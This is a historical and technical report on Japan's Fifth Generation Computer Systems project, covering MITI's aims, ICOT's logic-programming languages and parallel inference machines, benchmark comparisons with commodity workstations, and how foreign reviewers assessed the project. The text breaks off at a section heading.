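# Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project and the record of state-directed technology races

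## What the Fifth Generation project was and what a technology race means

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project (FGCS) was a Japanese national research programme that ran from 1982 to 1992, with a smaller follow-on until 1995. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) planned and funded it. A new laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), ran it with staff on loan from the country's computer makers. The aim was to build a computer with hundreds of processors working at once that would use logic to reason from stored knowledge, whereas existing machines mostly did arithmetic. Rival governments took the announcement as the start of a race, and people still cite the project in arguments about what happens when a state sets out to lead a technology.

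Engineers of the time sorted computers into generations by their electronic parts. The first generation used vacuum tubes, the second transistors, the third integrated circuits (many transistors on one chip), and the fourth microprocessors, which put a central processor on one chip. The Japanese planners instead defined the fifth generation by how the machine would work and what people could do with it, and left new electronic devices to a separate project.

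ICOT built the machine around logic programming, in which a program is a set of facts and logical rules, and running it means proving a statement from them. A programmer might enter two facts, that Aiko is Ken's parent and that Ken is Yumi's parent, and one rule, that a parent's parent is a grandparent. When a user asks who Yumi's grandparents are, the machine searches for a proof and returns Aiko. Each step in the proof is a logical inference, and the project measured its machines' speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS) or millions of them (MLIPS). Different processors can search different branches of a proof at the same time, so logic programming seemed well suited to parallel hardware.

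### Why MITI wanted a project of its own

MITI did not command Japanese firms, despite its reputation abroad for steering industry. *通商産業政策（1980～2000年）の概要 （7） 機械情報産業政策* (Kawamura and Takeda, 2014), a summary of the ministry's official history, describes the usual procedure. An advisory council wrote a "vision" for an industry, a temporary law let the government list favoured products, and public banks lent to the firms making them. Under a 1978 law, the Japan Development Bank lent 95 billion yen up to fiscal 1984, 86 percent of it to electronics.

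From the early 1960s MITI also organised research consortia, temporary bodies in which competing firms do agreed research together, often with government money. Ray (1993), in *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*, drew on interviews with company staff and officials and found that these consortia involved a good deal of bargaining. Firms guarded whatever was close to market, their ambitions often clashed with the ministry's, and MITI also had to deal with rival ministries.

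Most of this had supported catch-up work, which copies or matches existing products. Ray argues that while IBM was ahead, officials and firms could see what to aim for and agreed fairly easily. Once Japanese makers had caught up in parts of the business, the ministry had to decide whether to fund frontier work, which tries to create something nobody has built.

Concern for Japan's reputation gave it reason to do so. The Christian Science Monitor's *A byte closer to `thinking' computer*, a 1986 report from ICOT, praised the Japanese for fine workmanship and for adapting others' ideas. Less friendly critics said that Japan used foreign science and contributed nothing in return. This criticism was awkward because trade disputes were getting worse. In April 1981, under American pressure, Japan began to limit its car exports to the United States. Kawamura and Takeda record that two months later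 the ministry's advisory council on the information industry called for more basic and advanced technology and for a Japanese contribution to computing worldwide.

The planners took the same line. The Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body backed by government and industry, did the preparatory study. In its *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981), the planners wrote that Japan would "no longer need chase the more developed countries" and should set its own goals. They also expected the project to give the country "bargaining power". The official evaluation committee wrote in the project's final evaluation report, *第五世代コンピュータ・プロジェクト 最終評価報告書* (1993), that the name "fifth generation" was meant to convey technology that would count as creative and pioneering by world standards. The project therefore had a diplomatic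 purpose from the start, which it could partly achieve without selling a computer.

### The plan of 1981

MITI's Electronics Policy Division organised the study, which began in 1979 under a committee chaired by Tohru Moto-oka, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tokyo. The committee's members came from universities, the government's Electrotechnical Laboratory, the state telephone company NTT and the computer makers, and included a manager from the Fuji Bank. Japan announced the national project in October 1981 (Warren, 1982, *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact*). The announcement came at an international conference, where foreign specialists heard the committee's results.

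The ambitions were very broad. JIPDEC listed 26 research themes in seven groups and expected the machines to raise productivity in farming, fishing and services, save energy, help Japan cope with an ageing population and strengthen it in international competition. Some targets were specific:

- a translation system handling 100,000 words and several languages
- a question-answering system with at least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules
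- a typewriter that took dictation
- a store of 100,000 pictures that users could search
- a program for the board game Go that would rise from roughly tenth kyu, the level of a casual player, to about first dan, the lowest expert grade

The original goal for the reasoning hardware was 100 million logical inferences per second (MLIPS), when a typical workstation ran at perhaps 0.1 MLIPS. JIPDEC scheduled complete prototypes for 1990.

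The planners saw the problem of how firmly to fix all this in advance, but did not quite solve it. They conceded that nobody can set a rigid target for long-term research, and wrote that finding a dead end early is worth as much as a success. They proposed to start with six candidate machine designs, cut them to three in the middle stage, and finish with one or two. But they also wanted the project's basic ideas written down and left unchanged unless someone found a clear error.

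### ICOT, its staff and its timetable

MITI and industry set up ICOT together in 1982. The participants were the Electrotechnical Laboratory and eight manufacturers: Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba, Mitsubishi Electric, Oki, Matsushita and Sharp. According to Matsuda (1993), in *組織的知識創造の過程と研究マネジメントのメカニズム*, a study of how the project's researchers created knowledge together, ICOT was new in bringing researchers from rival firms and government laboratories into one institute. In most earlier national projects, the ministry gave each organisation a topic and some money, and each worked on its own premises.

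ICOT's engineers remained employees of their firms, which lent them to the institute, usually for three years, and then took them back. Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, judged this arrangement effective because researchers in Japan seldom moved between companies, so a new laboratory could not simply hire a team. They doubt, however, that the firms' skills complemented each other as much as they had in earlier consortia. The institute was small, and Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put its staff at around 100 young engineers. JIPDEC had planned for a central body of this kind to write specifications and supervise, while manufacturers, laboratories and universities carried out much of the work.

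The project ran in three stages, dated by the Japanese fiscal year, which begins in April. In the initial stage, fiscal 1982 to 1984, ICOT worked mainly on machines that reason one step at a time. It moved to parallel machines in the intermediate stage, fiscal 1985 to 1988. In the final stage, fiscal 1989 to 1992, it worked on parallel software, trial applications and the parallel inference machines (PIM), the project's last family of computers, with up to 512 processors each. International conferences in 1984 and 1988 followed the 1981 conference. The 1988 conference was held to report on the intermediate stage, according to *The 1988 International Conference on Fifth Generation Computer Systems* (1989), an account in a US Navy research bulletin.

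The closing conference began on 1 June 1992. *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過* (Hwang, 1992), a Korean policy analyst's assessment, reports that the Japanese government used the occasion to open all the results to Japanese and foreign users. The prototype was ready by then, about two years after JIPDEC's target date. From April 1993, ICOT ran a two-year follow-on project to merge the technology with existing computers and spread it as a research tool. In practice, this meant rewriting the software to run on machines other people already owned.

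Accounts differ on how much freedom the researchers had. *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, a summary ICOT prepared in 1992, reports that the detailed plan for each stage depended on the results of the one before. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, a foreign reviewer complained that the duration, phases, milestones and hardware had been fixed beforehand, in a framework better suited to industrial development than to ten years of basic research. Both descriptions are probably fair, because ICOT kept the framework but changed some of the research topics. It gave up building speech and image systems partway through, once it became clear how much background knowledge they would need, and later added legal reasoning and genetics, which had not been in the original plan.

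### The money

The evaluation committee put the cost at about 54 billion yen over eleven fiscal years. Ishikawa gives 54.15 billion. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*, a page by Japan's main computing society, also gives 54 billion, but its wording follows the official evaluation so closely that it is hardly an independent check. The two-year follow-on brought the total to a little under 57 billion yen, so it cost less than 3 billion.

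Dollar figures vary much more, because the yen roughly doubled in value while the project ran. Ishikawa's figure of $416.54 million converts 54.15 billion yen at 130 yen to the dollar. In 1982 a dollar bought close to 250 yen, and at that rate the same amount comes to about $217 million. Some accounts convert the full 57 billion yen to $320 million, which implies a rate of about 178. None of these figures is exactly wrong, but a reader comparing them could conclude that the budget had doubled or halved when only the exchange rate had changed.

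A ten-year total quoted at the launch was a projection, not a commitment, because under the scheme described in *R&D History of the FGCS Project* the government was to set the research budget according to achievements. The gap between such a total and the 54 billion yen spent therefore does not by itself show that MITI cut the budget or became less committed. Spending in the final stage also fell short of a reported figure, and that may not have been a cut either. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported that MITI would provide about $240 million between 1989 and 1992, or 31 billion yen at Ishikawa's rate. Spending peaked at 7.2 billion yen in 1991, so the four years cannot have cost more than 29 billion yen.

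### What counts as a race

In this report, a state-directed programme is one in which a government sets the goal, the technical route and the schedule, whoever does the work. *Toward the Future*, an MIT working paper on Japanese software, points out that most of the Fifth Generation project's personnel came from private firms, but the project still fits this definition. In commercial competition, firms choose their own goals and methods, risk mainly their own money, and stop when customers stop buying or investors stop funding them. Many cases fall in between, since governments also buy computers and pay for university research without specifying which machine to build.

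Race pressure is the push on a government or firm to go faster because it believes a rival may get there first. The rival need not be racing. Japan was unusually open for a competitor. ICOT published its research for both Japanese and foreign readers, and Tech Monitor reported that MITI would give foreign companies free access to the patents. JIPDEC had even recommended publicity abroad to prevent misconceptions about the project. A government in London or Washington could still look at the plan, conclude that its own country was falling behind, and act on that belief.

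People who argue about state-led technology races often confuse two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether work on a state's plan keeps its pace or fades when the initial money runs out. The second is whether the plan makes rivals spend more or move sooner. A ministry can fund its plan to the end while everyone else loses interest, but it can also frighten other governments into starting programmes that continue after its own has closed.

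In this report, pressure is "sustained" if budgets and pace continue beyond the first funding cycle, and "stalled" if they do not. A funding cycle is the period for which a government commits money before it has to decide again. The Fifth Generation project's first cycle was its initial stage, which ended in March 1985.

Renewed budgets are the easiest sign of sustained pressure to find, but they are weak evidence of a race here, because all three stages were in the plan from the beginning and a ministry may go on paying simply because it said it would. MITI funded the intermediate stage and then the final one, the latter after an advisory panel told it in August 1987 to respect market forces and only support what firms chose to do. The budget for the follow-on project is better evidence. It was under 1.5 billion yen a year, about a fifth of the 1991 peak.

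A shortened schedule would be stronger evidence of a race, since a government that believes a rival is close has a reason to bring its dates forward. Japan's timetable got longer, even though foreign governments announced competing programmes in the meantime. JIPDEC wanted prototypes in 1990, and ICOT showed the finished system in 1992.

Continued reaction by rivals is the hardest sign to interpret. Ray cites a count of some 20 national programmes that followed the Japanese announcement, but these launches show only a first reaction. The pressure counts as sustained only if rivals are still adjusting their budgets or dates to what Japan is doing several years later. The reaction may also have had little to do with speed. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the main effect abroad was on how governments organised research, particularly in Europe,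 where companies and universities had had little contact before. Ray observes that Japan's competitors used the project extensively to justify a more interventionist policy. Some of the officials and researchers who did so had presumably wanted such a policy already. If so, the count of 20 overstates what the Japanese plan caused.

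## What the machines could do, and how they compared with commercial workstations

The speed of the reasoning hardware was the easiest part of the 1981 plan to check. The planners wanted at least 100 million inferences per second and hoped for up to 1 billion, and by 1992 ICOT had large machines that it could time. Whether those machines hit the target depends partly on what counts as an inference. They must also be compared with the ordinary workstations of the time to judge whether hitting it mattered.

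### How to count an inference

Prolog is the best-known logic programming language, and ICOT's first machines ran a version of it. This Prolog program joins two lists:

```
append([], Ys, Ys).
append([X|Xs], Ys, [X|Zs]) :- append(Xs, Ys, Zs).
```

The first line is the fact that joining the empty list to any list Ys gives Ys. The second line is a rule, in which `[X|Xs]` means a list whose first item is X and whose other items are Xs, and `:-` means "if". So if joining Xs to Ys gives Zs, then joining `[X|Xs]` to Ys gives `[X|Zs]`.

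Suppose a user asks the machine to join [a, b] to [c]. The list [a, b] is not empty, so only the rule fits. The machine puts a at the front of the answer, which leaves the smaller problem of joining [b] to [c]. The rule fits again and adds b. The machine now has to join the empty list to [c]. The fact gives [c] for this case, so the full answer is [a, b, c].

Joining a list of two items to another list takes three inferences. In each one, the machine takes a statement it has to prove (a goal), finds a fact or rule that fits, and replaces the goal with whatever is left to prove. Joining a list of n items to another list always takes n + 1 inferences.

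Published speeds usually come from a slightly longer program called naive reverse, which reverses a list by reversing everything after the first item and then joining that item to the end. For 30 items, reversing takes 31 inferences and joining takes 1 + 2 + ... + 30 = 465, for a total of 496. *The Wonder Years of Sequential Prolog Implementation* (Van Roy, 1993), a survey of Prolog systems, gives the same total and a time of 53.7 milliseconds on the DEC-10, a large computer that ran an early fast Prolog in 1977. That is about 9,200 LIPS.

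Van Roy leaves LIPS figures out of his comparisons because the amount of work in one inference varies too much. A step of `append` just copies one item, with no arithmetic and no alternatives to keep track of. ICOT's PSI-II workstation ran naive reverse 41 times as fast as the DEC-10, but it ran a database query with a lot of multiplication and division only 10 times as fast. A LIPS figure also doesn't account for the price of the machine or, if it comes from one processor, the time that processors in a parallel machine spend waiting for each other.

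### Why logic seemed to connect AI with parallel hardware

In most programming languages the order of instructions matters, because one instruction can overwrite a value that another still needs. A programmer who wants to use many processors has to work out which instructions can safely run at the same time. In pure logic programming, a variable never changes once it has a value, and the parts of a proof can be done in any order, so in principle the machine can divide up the work itself. Different processors can try different rules that fit the same goal, or prove different conditions of the same rule.

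Logic also suited the kind of AI the planners had in mind. In *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, an essay written during the project but published online later, Kowalski (2009) credited the Japanese with seeing that logic was as useful for databases and software specification as for AI. Programmers could therefore use one language to store knowledge, query it and spread the work across processors.

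ICOT's researchers treated this link as a conjecture when they started, and four years later they thought they had largely confirmed it. But by then they had moved to a language that no longer tried alternative rules automatically.

### The sequential machines

ICOT began with machines that made one inference at a time. Mitsubishi and Oki manufactured its Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), a single-user workstation. The first model, which had a 5 MHz clock, started running in December 1983. Each word of memory had an extra 8-bit tag that showed its data type, so the processor could check types quickly. According to Van Roy, the machine's main advantage was its 80 megabytes of memory, a huge amount at the time, rather than its speed.

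The PSI-I arrived just too early to use the most important software idea in the field, the Warren Abstract Machine (WAM). David Warren, who soon afterwards helped found the Prolog company Quintus, developed the WAM in 1983 as a set of simple instructions that match Prolog's basic operations. It let a compiler break a Prolog program into small steps that suited many kinds of processor. When programmers later put a WAM system on the PSI-I, it ran twice as fast as the original software.

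ICOT designed the next two models around the WAM. The PSI-II of December 1986 ran three to four times as fast as the PSI-I with its original software, and the PSI-III of late 1990 ran two to three times as fast as the PSI-II. Mitsubishi sold the machines in Japan, but most of the 500 or so PSI-IIs went to ICOT.

Commercial workstations improved faster. Van Roy compared systems on five small programs, taking the DEC-10's speed as 1:

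| Prolog system and machine | Kind of hardware | Naive reverse | Average of five programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESP on PSI-II (1986) | special | 41 | 16 |
| SEPIA on KCM (1989) | special | 83 | 32 |
| Aquarius on VLSI-BAM (1991) | special | 270 | 72 |
| SICStus on Sun SPARCstation 1+ | commodity | 39 | 17 |
| Aquarius on Sun SPARCstation 1+ | commodity | 120 | 29 |
| Aquarius on DECstation 5000 | commodity | 180 | 71 |
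| Parma on a MIPS R3000 workstation | commodity | 330 | 140 |

The KCM was a European Prolog machine, and the VLSI-BAM was a chip from the University of California, Berkeley. SICStus was a cheap and popular Swedish Prolog, and its 1991 version running on an ordinary Sun workstation roughly matched the PSI-II.

The comparison omits the PSI-III, but at two to three times the PSI-II's average, it would fall between 32 and 48. That is well ahead of SICStus on the Sun and well behind Parma, a research compiler that was running on a general-purpose chip by 1990. In a 1989 test, the CHI-II, from ICOT's other line of sequential machines, ran compiled Prolog only 1.5 times as fast as Quintus Prolog did on a Sun-4.

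These numbers probably overstate the commodity machines' performance a little. Van Roy warns that the test programs are small, that many developers had tuned their systems for them, and that Aquarius and Parma slow down on large programs unless someone adjusts the program. Even so, by 1990 a specialized Prolog workstation had at best a modest lead over general-purpose machines, and the best new compilers had already erased it.

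### From Prolog to KL1

The `append` program can also run backwards. If a Prolog user asks which two lists join to make [a, b], the machine finds all three answers: the empty list and [a, b], then [a] and [b], then [a, b] and the empty list. It tries one line of the program, and when the user wants another answer, it goes back and tries the other line, which programmers call backtracking. A Prolog programmer can therefore describe a problem and leave the searching to the machine.

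Searching in parallel is much harder to manage. If every step offers two alternatives, 20 steps produce more than a million branches, and each branch needs its own record of what the variables stand for. A machine would soon run out of processors and memory if it pursued them all at once, so it would need a way to choose which ones to pursue.

ICOT responded by giving up automatic search. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a history of the language, traces the change to a family of "committed-choice" languages that other groups were also developing. In 1985, ICOT researcher Kazunori Ueda designed the project's version, Guarded Horn Clauses, which became the basis for its core language, Kernel Language 1 (KL1). Every rule in KL1 has a guard, a test that must succeed before the machine can use the rule. Once one guard succeeds, the machine uses that rule and permanently discards the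 others.

Chikayama and Fujise (1998), who both worked on the language, describe running a KL1 program as rewriting goals into smaller goals. Each rewriting is called a "reduction", and many can happen at once. A goal that needs data from another goal waits until the data arrive. The order of the reductions does not change the result unless the programmer deliberately writes something that depends on timing. Chikayama and Fujise therefore consider parallel programs far easier to write in KL1 than in ordinary languages.

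A KL1 version of `append` can join lists, and it can pass on the start of the answer while still working on the rest. But it cannot split [a, b], because it chooses a rule by checking whether the first list is empty. That query supplies no first list, so the goal waits forever.

*Parallel Basic Software* (Chikayama, 1994), ICOT's report on the follow-on project, acknowledged that this put KL1 at a lower level than Prolog. Programmers who needed search had to write it themselves or use a separate tool. The main tool was MGTP, a theorem prover that ICOT wrote in KL1. It works forwards from the axioms, building up possible solutions until it finds one or runs out.

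MGTP did well on some problems and settled an open question about quasigroups, a type of algebraic structure. It was weaker on others, partly because it derived many facts irrelevant to the theorem. Application programmers also disliked its notation. ICOT improved the prover during the follow-on, but programs still had to add search to the language. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* suggests that the word "kernel" reflected a hope of eventually restoring Prolog's search, and notes that KL1 stayed basically the same to the end.

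In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, written around the time of the 1992 conference, Tärnlund thought well of KL1 but agreed that languages of this kind depart from the declarative idea of logic programming, in which a program states what is true. These languages are good at coordinating many activities at once, which is why ICOT could write a whole operating system, PIMOS, in KL1. But the original case for logic was that one language would handle both reasoning and parallelism, and KL1 handled parallelism much better than reasoning.

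### The parallel machines

ICOT built a prototype parallel machine, the Multi-PSI, during the intermediate stage. It used PSI processors, so the engineers had to develop only one new piece of hardware, a network controller, according to *Multi-PSI*, an ICOT summary. Programmers could write PIMOS and their first applications on it while colleagues designed the PIMs.

The 1981 planners had meant to finish with one or two designs. ICOT finished with five, which *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* describes:

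| Model | Maximum processors | Arrangement | Time per processor cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIM/p | 512 | 64 clusters of 8, hypercube network | 60 nanoseconds (design figure) |
| PIM/m | 256 | single processors, grid network | 65 nanoseconds |
| PIM/c | 256 | 32 clusters of 8, crossbar switch | 50 nanoseconds (design figure) |
| PIM/k | 16 | one cluster with two levels of fast memory | 100 nanoseconds |
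| PIM/i | 16 | two clusters of 8 | 100 nanoseconds (design figure) |

In a cluster, several processors share one memory. The two small models let engineers study what happens inside a cluster, and the large ones also had to run real software. PIM/m was compatible with the Multi-PSI, so it could run the existing programs. The cycle times correspond to clock speeds of 10 to 20 MHz, while the Sun and MIPS workstations in Van Roy's comparison ran at 25 MHz.

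Manuel Hermenegildo, then at the University of Texas at Austin, spent two weeks at ICOT in 1988, while it was designing the PIM. In his trip report, *Research on Parallel Logic Language Implementation and Architecture at ICOT*, he expressed admiration for the researchers but called their approach to hardware "build first-measure later". He found that some decisions affecting real hardware rested on small simulations, perhaps of a single program. He also feared that ICOT would finalize the PIM design before it had learned from the Multi-PSI.

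One feature, a fast way of calling small routines, took up so much circuitry that each PIM board would hold one processor where commercial designs held two. Hermenegildo wanted a simulation to show that the feature was justified. He also thought KL1 ran too slowly. It was in many ways a lower-level language than Prolog and did less for the programmer, so he saw no good reason for it to run slower than Prolog on most machines. He thought better compilers would speed it up more than waiting for new hardware.

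### Did the machines reach the target?

ICOT's fact sheet *What is PIM?* put the speed of one PIM/p or PIM/m processor at 300,000 to 600,000 reductions per second, measured on `append`. It put a full PIM/p, with 512 processors, at about 250 million reductions per second. Tärnlund put "a PIM" at about 100 million logical inferences per second (MLIPS). Both figures meet the minimum target, but neither is close to 1 billion.

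The size of the machine probably explains most of the gap between the two figures. ICOT's 250 million was for a machine twice as large as the biggest PIM/m, the model Tärnlund mentions ICOT used for demonstrations. The PIM/m had at most 256 processors, which at ICOT's rate per processor would give between 77 million and 154 million reductions per second. Its designers claimed a peak of 128 MLIPS, so "about 100" is a reasonable round number for it.

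The two figures also use different units, since ICOT counted reductions in KL1 and the planners of 1981 had thought in terms of logical inferences. For `append` the two counts are the same, one per step. But a Prolog system may have to save enough information at a step to come back and try another rule, which a KL1 system never has to do. Tärnlund noticed this and wrote that "these LIPS may not quite be the original LIPS". He still thought ICOT had more than met its target.

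A bigger difficulty is that the 250 million figure seems to be one processor's speed multiplied by 512. Dividing it by 512 gives about 490,000 per processor, well within the range ICOT measured for one processor working alone. The figure therefore seems to assume all 512 processors stay busy and never wait for each other. Hermenegildo estimated in 1988 that fetching data from another cluster might take 500 times as long as fetching it locally. Chikayama reported that communication delays were still considerable in the finished machines, despite special hardware to reduce them, and that programmers had to keep data near the processors that used it. They could do this without losing much parallelism for many problems, but not all. The 250 million figure is best read as an upper limit that a real program might approach if its work divided up neatly.

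Parma, which ran Prolog with its search intact, had a naive reverse result that works out to about 3 million LIPS on a single MIPS chip. By the same multiplication, about 80 of these chips would equal a 512-processor PIM/p on paper. Simply wiring 80 workstations together would not have reached that speed, but the comparison shows that the PIM's headline speed came largely from the number of processors rather than the speed of each one.

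### PIM against KLIC

ICOT carried out the most direct test of its own hardware during the follow-on project. By then its engineers wanted outsiders to use the software, and Chikayama listed the obstacles: nobody had designed the PIMs with cost in mind, KL1 was the only high-level language they ran, and newcomers had to learn an unfamiliar operating system. ICOT therefore wrote KLIC, a version of KL1 for ordinary Unix workstations. KLIC translates a KL1 program into C, which almost every computer supports, and the machine's own C compiler then compiles the result.

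In *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines*, Kumon and Hatazawa (1994) compared ICOT's original KL1 system with KLIC at three scales. They began with single processors and a set of small programs that included naive reverse. Comparing a PIM with a workstation would have mixed the effects of hardware and software, so they ran both the original system and KLIC's sequential core on a PIM/p and examined how each executed its instructions. They also ran a program called life, presumably the well-known simulation in which each cell of a grid changes according to its neighbours, and found that it behaved quite differently from `append`.

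Chikayama, summarising this work, reported that the two systems ran at about the same speed on average. ICOT had not expected this. The original system used the PIM's special features, while KLIC used only simple instructions of the kind found on any modern processor. ICOT had also more than doubled the original system's speed during the two-year follow-on, so KLIC was not being compared with a neglected old version.

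Chikayama offered three likely reasons. The original system carried extra machinery for sharing memory between processors, which KLIC's sequential core lacked. It used 64 bits for each pointer (a reference to a memory location) where KLIC used 32, so less of its data fit in the fast cache memory. It also used a method of reclaiming memory whose overhead turned out to outweigh its benefits.

That method marked each pointer with a single bit to show whether anything else was using the same data, so the machine could reuse the space at once if nothing was. The PIM had hardware to support it. In 1988 Hermenegildo suspected that it would perform no better overall than the ordinary method, which periodically stops the program to reclaim memory, and he urged ICOT to test it before building it in. By 1994 ICOT had found the bit useful for updating data safely but not very effective for reclaiming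 memory, and KLIC does not use it.

The original system was clearly better at setting aside a goal that has to wait for data, which takes KLIC much longer, but ICOT found few applications in which this happened often. The result is also a little less damaging than it sounds, because a system that is ready for parallel work has to do extra checking even when it runs on one processor. Still, the special processor features took years to design, and on average they gave no visible speed advantage over plain compiled C.

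Kumon and Hatazawa then studied how a PIM cluster shares out work among its processors automatically, which saves the programmer from planning it. They modelled a very small program, measured how much faster it ran in parallel and estimated the overhead of distributing the work. In a summary, Chikayama calls automatic sharing within a cluster "reasonably efficient". Processors reclaiming memory in parallel hit a limit because they all used the same connection to the shared memory.

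At the largest scale, Kumon and Hatazawa used simple programs that depend heavily on communication between separate processors or clusters. The PIMs had their own network for this. KLIC sent messages through PVM (Parallel Virtual Machine), a software library that lets computers on a network work together, and Kumon and Hatazawa found that its performance depended entirely on PVM's. The special hardware had an advantage here because PIM software could use the network directly, while KLIC's messages had to pass through the operating system. Chikayama says this added considerable overhead. ICOT had to redesign some of its programs to communicate less.

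A single PIM processor can be roughly compared with a workstation. Chikayama found that KLIC ran standard programs about twice as fast as SICStus Prolog, largely because KLIC did not have to support backtracking. By Van Roy's figures, SICStus ran naive reverse at about 360,000 LIPS on a SPARCstation 1+. If the same ratio held on that machine, KLIC would have reached roughly 700,000 LIPS, compared with 300,000 to 600,000 for a PIM processor in 1992. The later improvements would have made the PIM processor as fast or somewhat faster, but by 1994 the SPARCstation 1+ was an old model.

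KLIC was easy to port to other machines. By November 1994 it ran on personal computers and on workstations from at least seven makers, and a parallel version worked on commercial multiprocessors from DEC and Sun. Porting the applications was harder, because ICOT had tied much of its best software to machines that hardly anyone outside the project owned. ICOT's *Notices for IFS KL1 Program Execution on KLIC* warned that the large programs relied heavily on PIMOS, which made transferring them "fairly difficult".

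### How long a hardware lead lasts

Suppose a special machine is ten times as fast as a commodity one when its engineers fix the design, and that commodity machines double in speed every 18 months. Commodity machines would catch up after about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10), or about five years. Over ten years they would become about 100 times as fast, so a design fixed at the start of a ten-year project would need a hundredfold lead just to match them at the end.

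Van Roy's comparison allows a rough check on the conventional doubling time of eighteen months. The average speed of the best Prolog system on general-purpose hardware rose 140-fold between the DEC-10 of 1977 and Parma in about 1990, doubling every 22 months. This includes gains from better compilers as well as faster chips. Even at this slower rate, commodity machines close a tenfold lead in about six years and become more than forty times faster in ten.

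ICOT kept improving its hardware over the ten years, and its later machines also benefited from better chips and compilers. Speed rose between 6 and 12 times in the seven years from the PSI-I to the PSI-III, or a doubling every 23 to 33 months. This was respectable progress for a small laboratory and its industrial partners, but commodity machines improved faster than either end of that range.

A tenfold lead was also far more than special hardware features usually delivered. The designers of the KCM and the VLSI-BAM measured speedups of 1.6 and 1.7 times from their Prolog hardware. With commodity speeds doubling every 18 months, leads of that size disappear in 12 to 14 months, less time than it normally takes to design, build and debug a new computer. Better compilers reduced the benefit further. The VLSI-BAM needed a third as many cycles as an earlier Berkeley chip to run the same program,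 and Van Roy attributes this to better compilation.

Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, wrote that he would be extremely surprised if special hardware made no difference, particularly for a logic language, whose basic operations are unlike those of ordinary programs. But he conceded that general-purpose machines might improve enough to cancel the advantage before a special one was ready. Van Roy (1995) reported that work on Prolog hardware had declined since 1990 because compilers and general-purpose machines had both improved so quickly.

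ICOT had a good reason to build a machine with hundreds of processors, because its researchers wanted to learn how to program one. Tärnlund thought that using more commercial hardware would have produced several of the same results and made them easier for others to repeat, but might also have pushed the software back towards conventional methods that are harder to run in parallel. These are fair reasons for the network and the size of the machines, but weaker ones for the custom processors, since KLIC ran as fast without their special features.

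The project's division into stages gave MITI and ICOT regular chances to reconsider the plan. By the end of the intermediate stage, ICOT was working on a KL1 system for the Sequent Symmetry, a commercial multiprocessor, and Hermenegildo had recommended comparing the PIM with such machines. If the plan had fixed the language and the research problems but reopened the choice of processor every three or four years, the project could have moved to commodity chips in 1989. ICOT instead stayed with custom hardware through the final stage, and did not release a version of KL1 that ran well on computers other than its own until the follow-on project.

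## How reviewers and participants judged the project

As the project was ending, ICOT asked foreign researchers to assess it. They did so on 3 June 1992, at a workshop during the closing conference, with two MITI officials in the audience. Some said that putting so much effort into hardware had been a mistake. Most still praised the project warmly and urged MITI to keep ICOT open.

Shapiro (1992), one of the speakers, called the event "psychological warfare" against the two officials and nicknamed the speakers the "Logic Programming Mafia". As far as he knew, nobody had coordinated the speeches, so he conceded that such uniform opinions might be sensible.

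### Who the reviewers were

Logic programming was a small field and the project had made it famous, so ICOT could hardly have found expert reviewers with nothing at stake. Shapiro had designed Concurrent Prolog, and Keith Clark of Imperial College London had co-designed a similar language. Koichi Furukawa, one of ICOT's research leaders, names both languages as forerunners of Guarded Horn Clauses in a history that Kahaner (1993) reprinted for American readers in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. David Warren, whose abstract machine ICOT had used in its workstations, wrote *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*. His group at Bristol had drawn on ICOT's work for its own system, Andorra-I, and hoped to collaborate with the institute.

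Other reviewers had worked alongside ICOT or inside it. Hervé Gallaire had built up ECRC, a similar European laboratory owned by the computer makers Bull, ICL and Siemens. In *Report on FGCS Project*, he hoped that his wish to have ECRC well thought of would not distort his comments. Tick (1992) claimed an "insider's view" in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, having held the first grant from an American scheme for visitors to the institute. Stickel (1992), who wrote *Report on ICOT*, had spent nine months there and written code used in some versions of its theorem prover, MGTP. Bibel had lectured at the 1981 conference and had encouraged ICOT in 1990 to emphasise theorem proving. He admitted that readers might consider his judgement biased, and asked what was wrong with sharing a vision in science.

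These people understood the work far better than any journalist, but they also stood to lose if ICOT closed, so their praise deserves less weight than their criticisms. It also deserves less weight than the opinion of Alain Michard of INRIA, France's national computing research institute, who worked on user interfaces and had never dealt with ICOT's researchers before. In *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, Michard (1992) admired the machine and the language but was less impressed by the applications, because he thought other groups had done similar things on ordinary computers.

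### One language for everything

According to Shapiro, the speakers agreed that Guarded Horn Clauses and the operating system PIMOS were the project's best results. Most thought the hardware would matter less in the long run.

Bibel particularly emphasized how the parts fitted together. ICOT had designed its processors to run KL1 and had built PIMOS, its databases and its reasoning programs on the same language, so any improvement to KL1 improved everything else without further work. Critics had long said that logic was unsuitable for an operating system, which has to keep track of things that constantly change, and ICOT had answered them with about 133,000 lines of working code. Warren compared this to climbing Everest, which shows what people can do but may bring no immediate economic benefit.

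Warren also thought that using a single language had hurt the project considerably. He considered KL1 too low-level for most users, who would have preferred something at least as capable as Prolog, and too high-level to serve as the bottom layer, because other languages would probably run faster on top of something simpler.

His larger complaint was that KL1 programmers had to plan the parallel work themselves, which is worthwhile only for problems that need an enormous amount of computing. But anyone with such a problem should first write the fastest possible program for one processor, in as low-level a language as necessary, and that is a reason not to use logic programming at all. Logic had more to offer for ordinary problems, where a system might find the parallelism automatically and save the programmer's time. Warren was hardly neutral, since his own group was building such a system,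 but the evidence in the previous section supports his point about how much work KL1 left to programmers. Gallaire thought it too early to choose between the two approaches, because nobody yet knew whether systems like Andorra-I would work on really large problems.

### Practical, but not shown to be better

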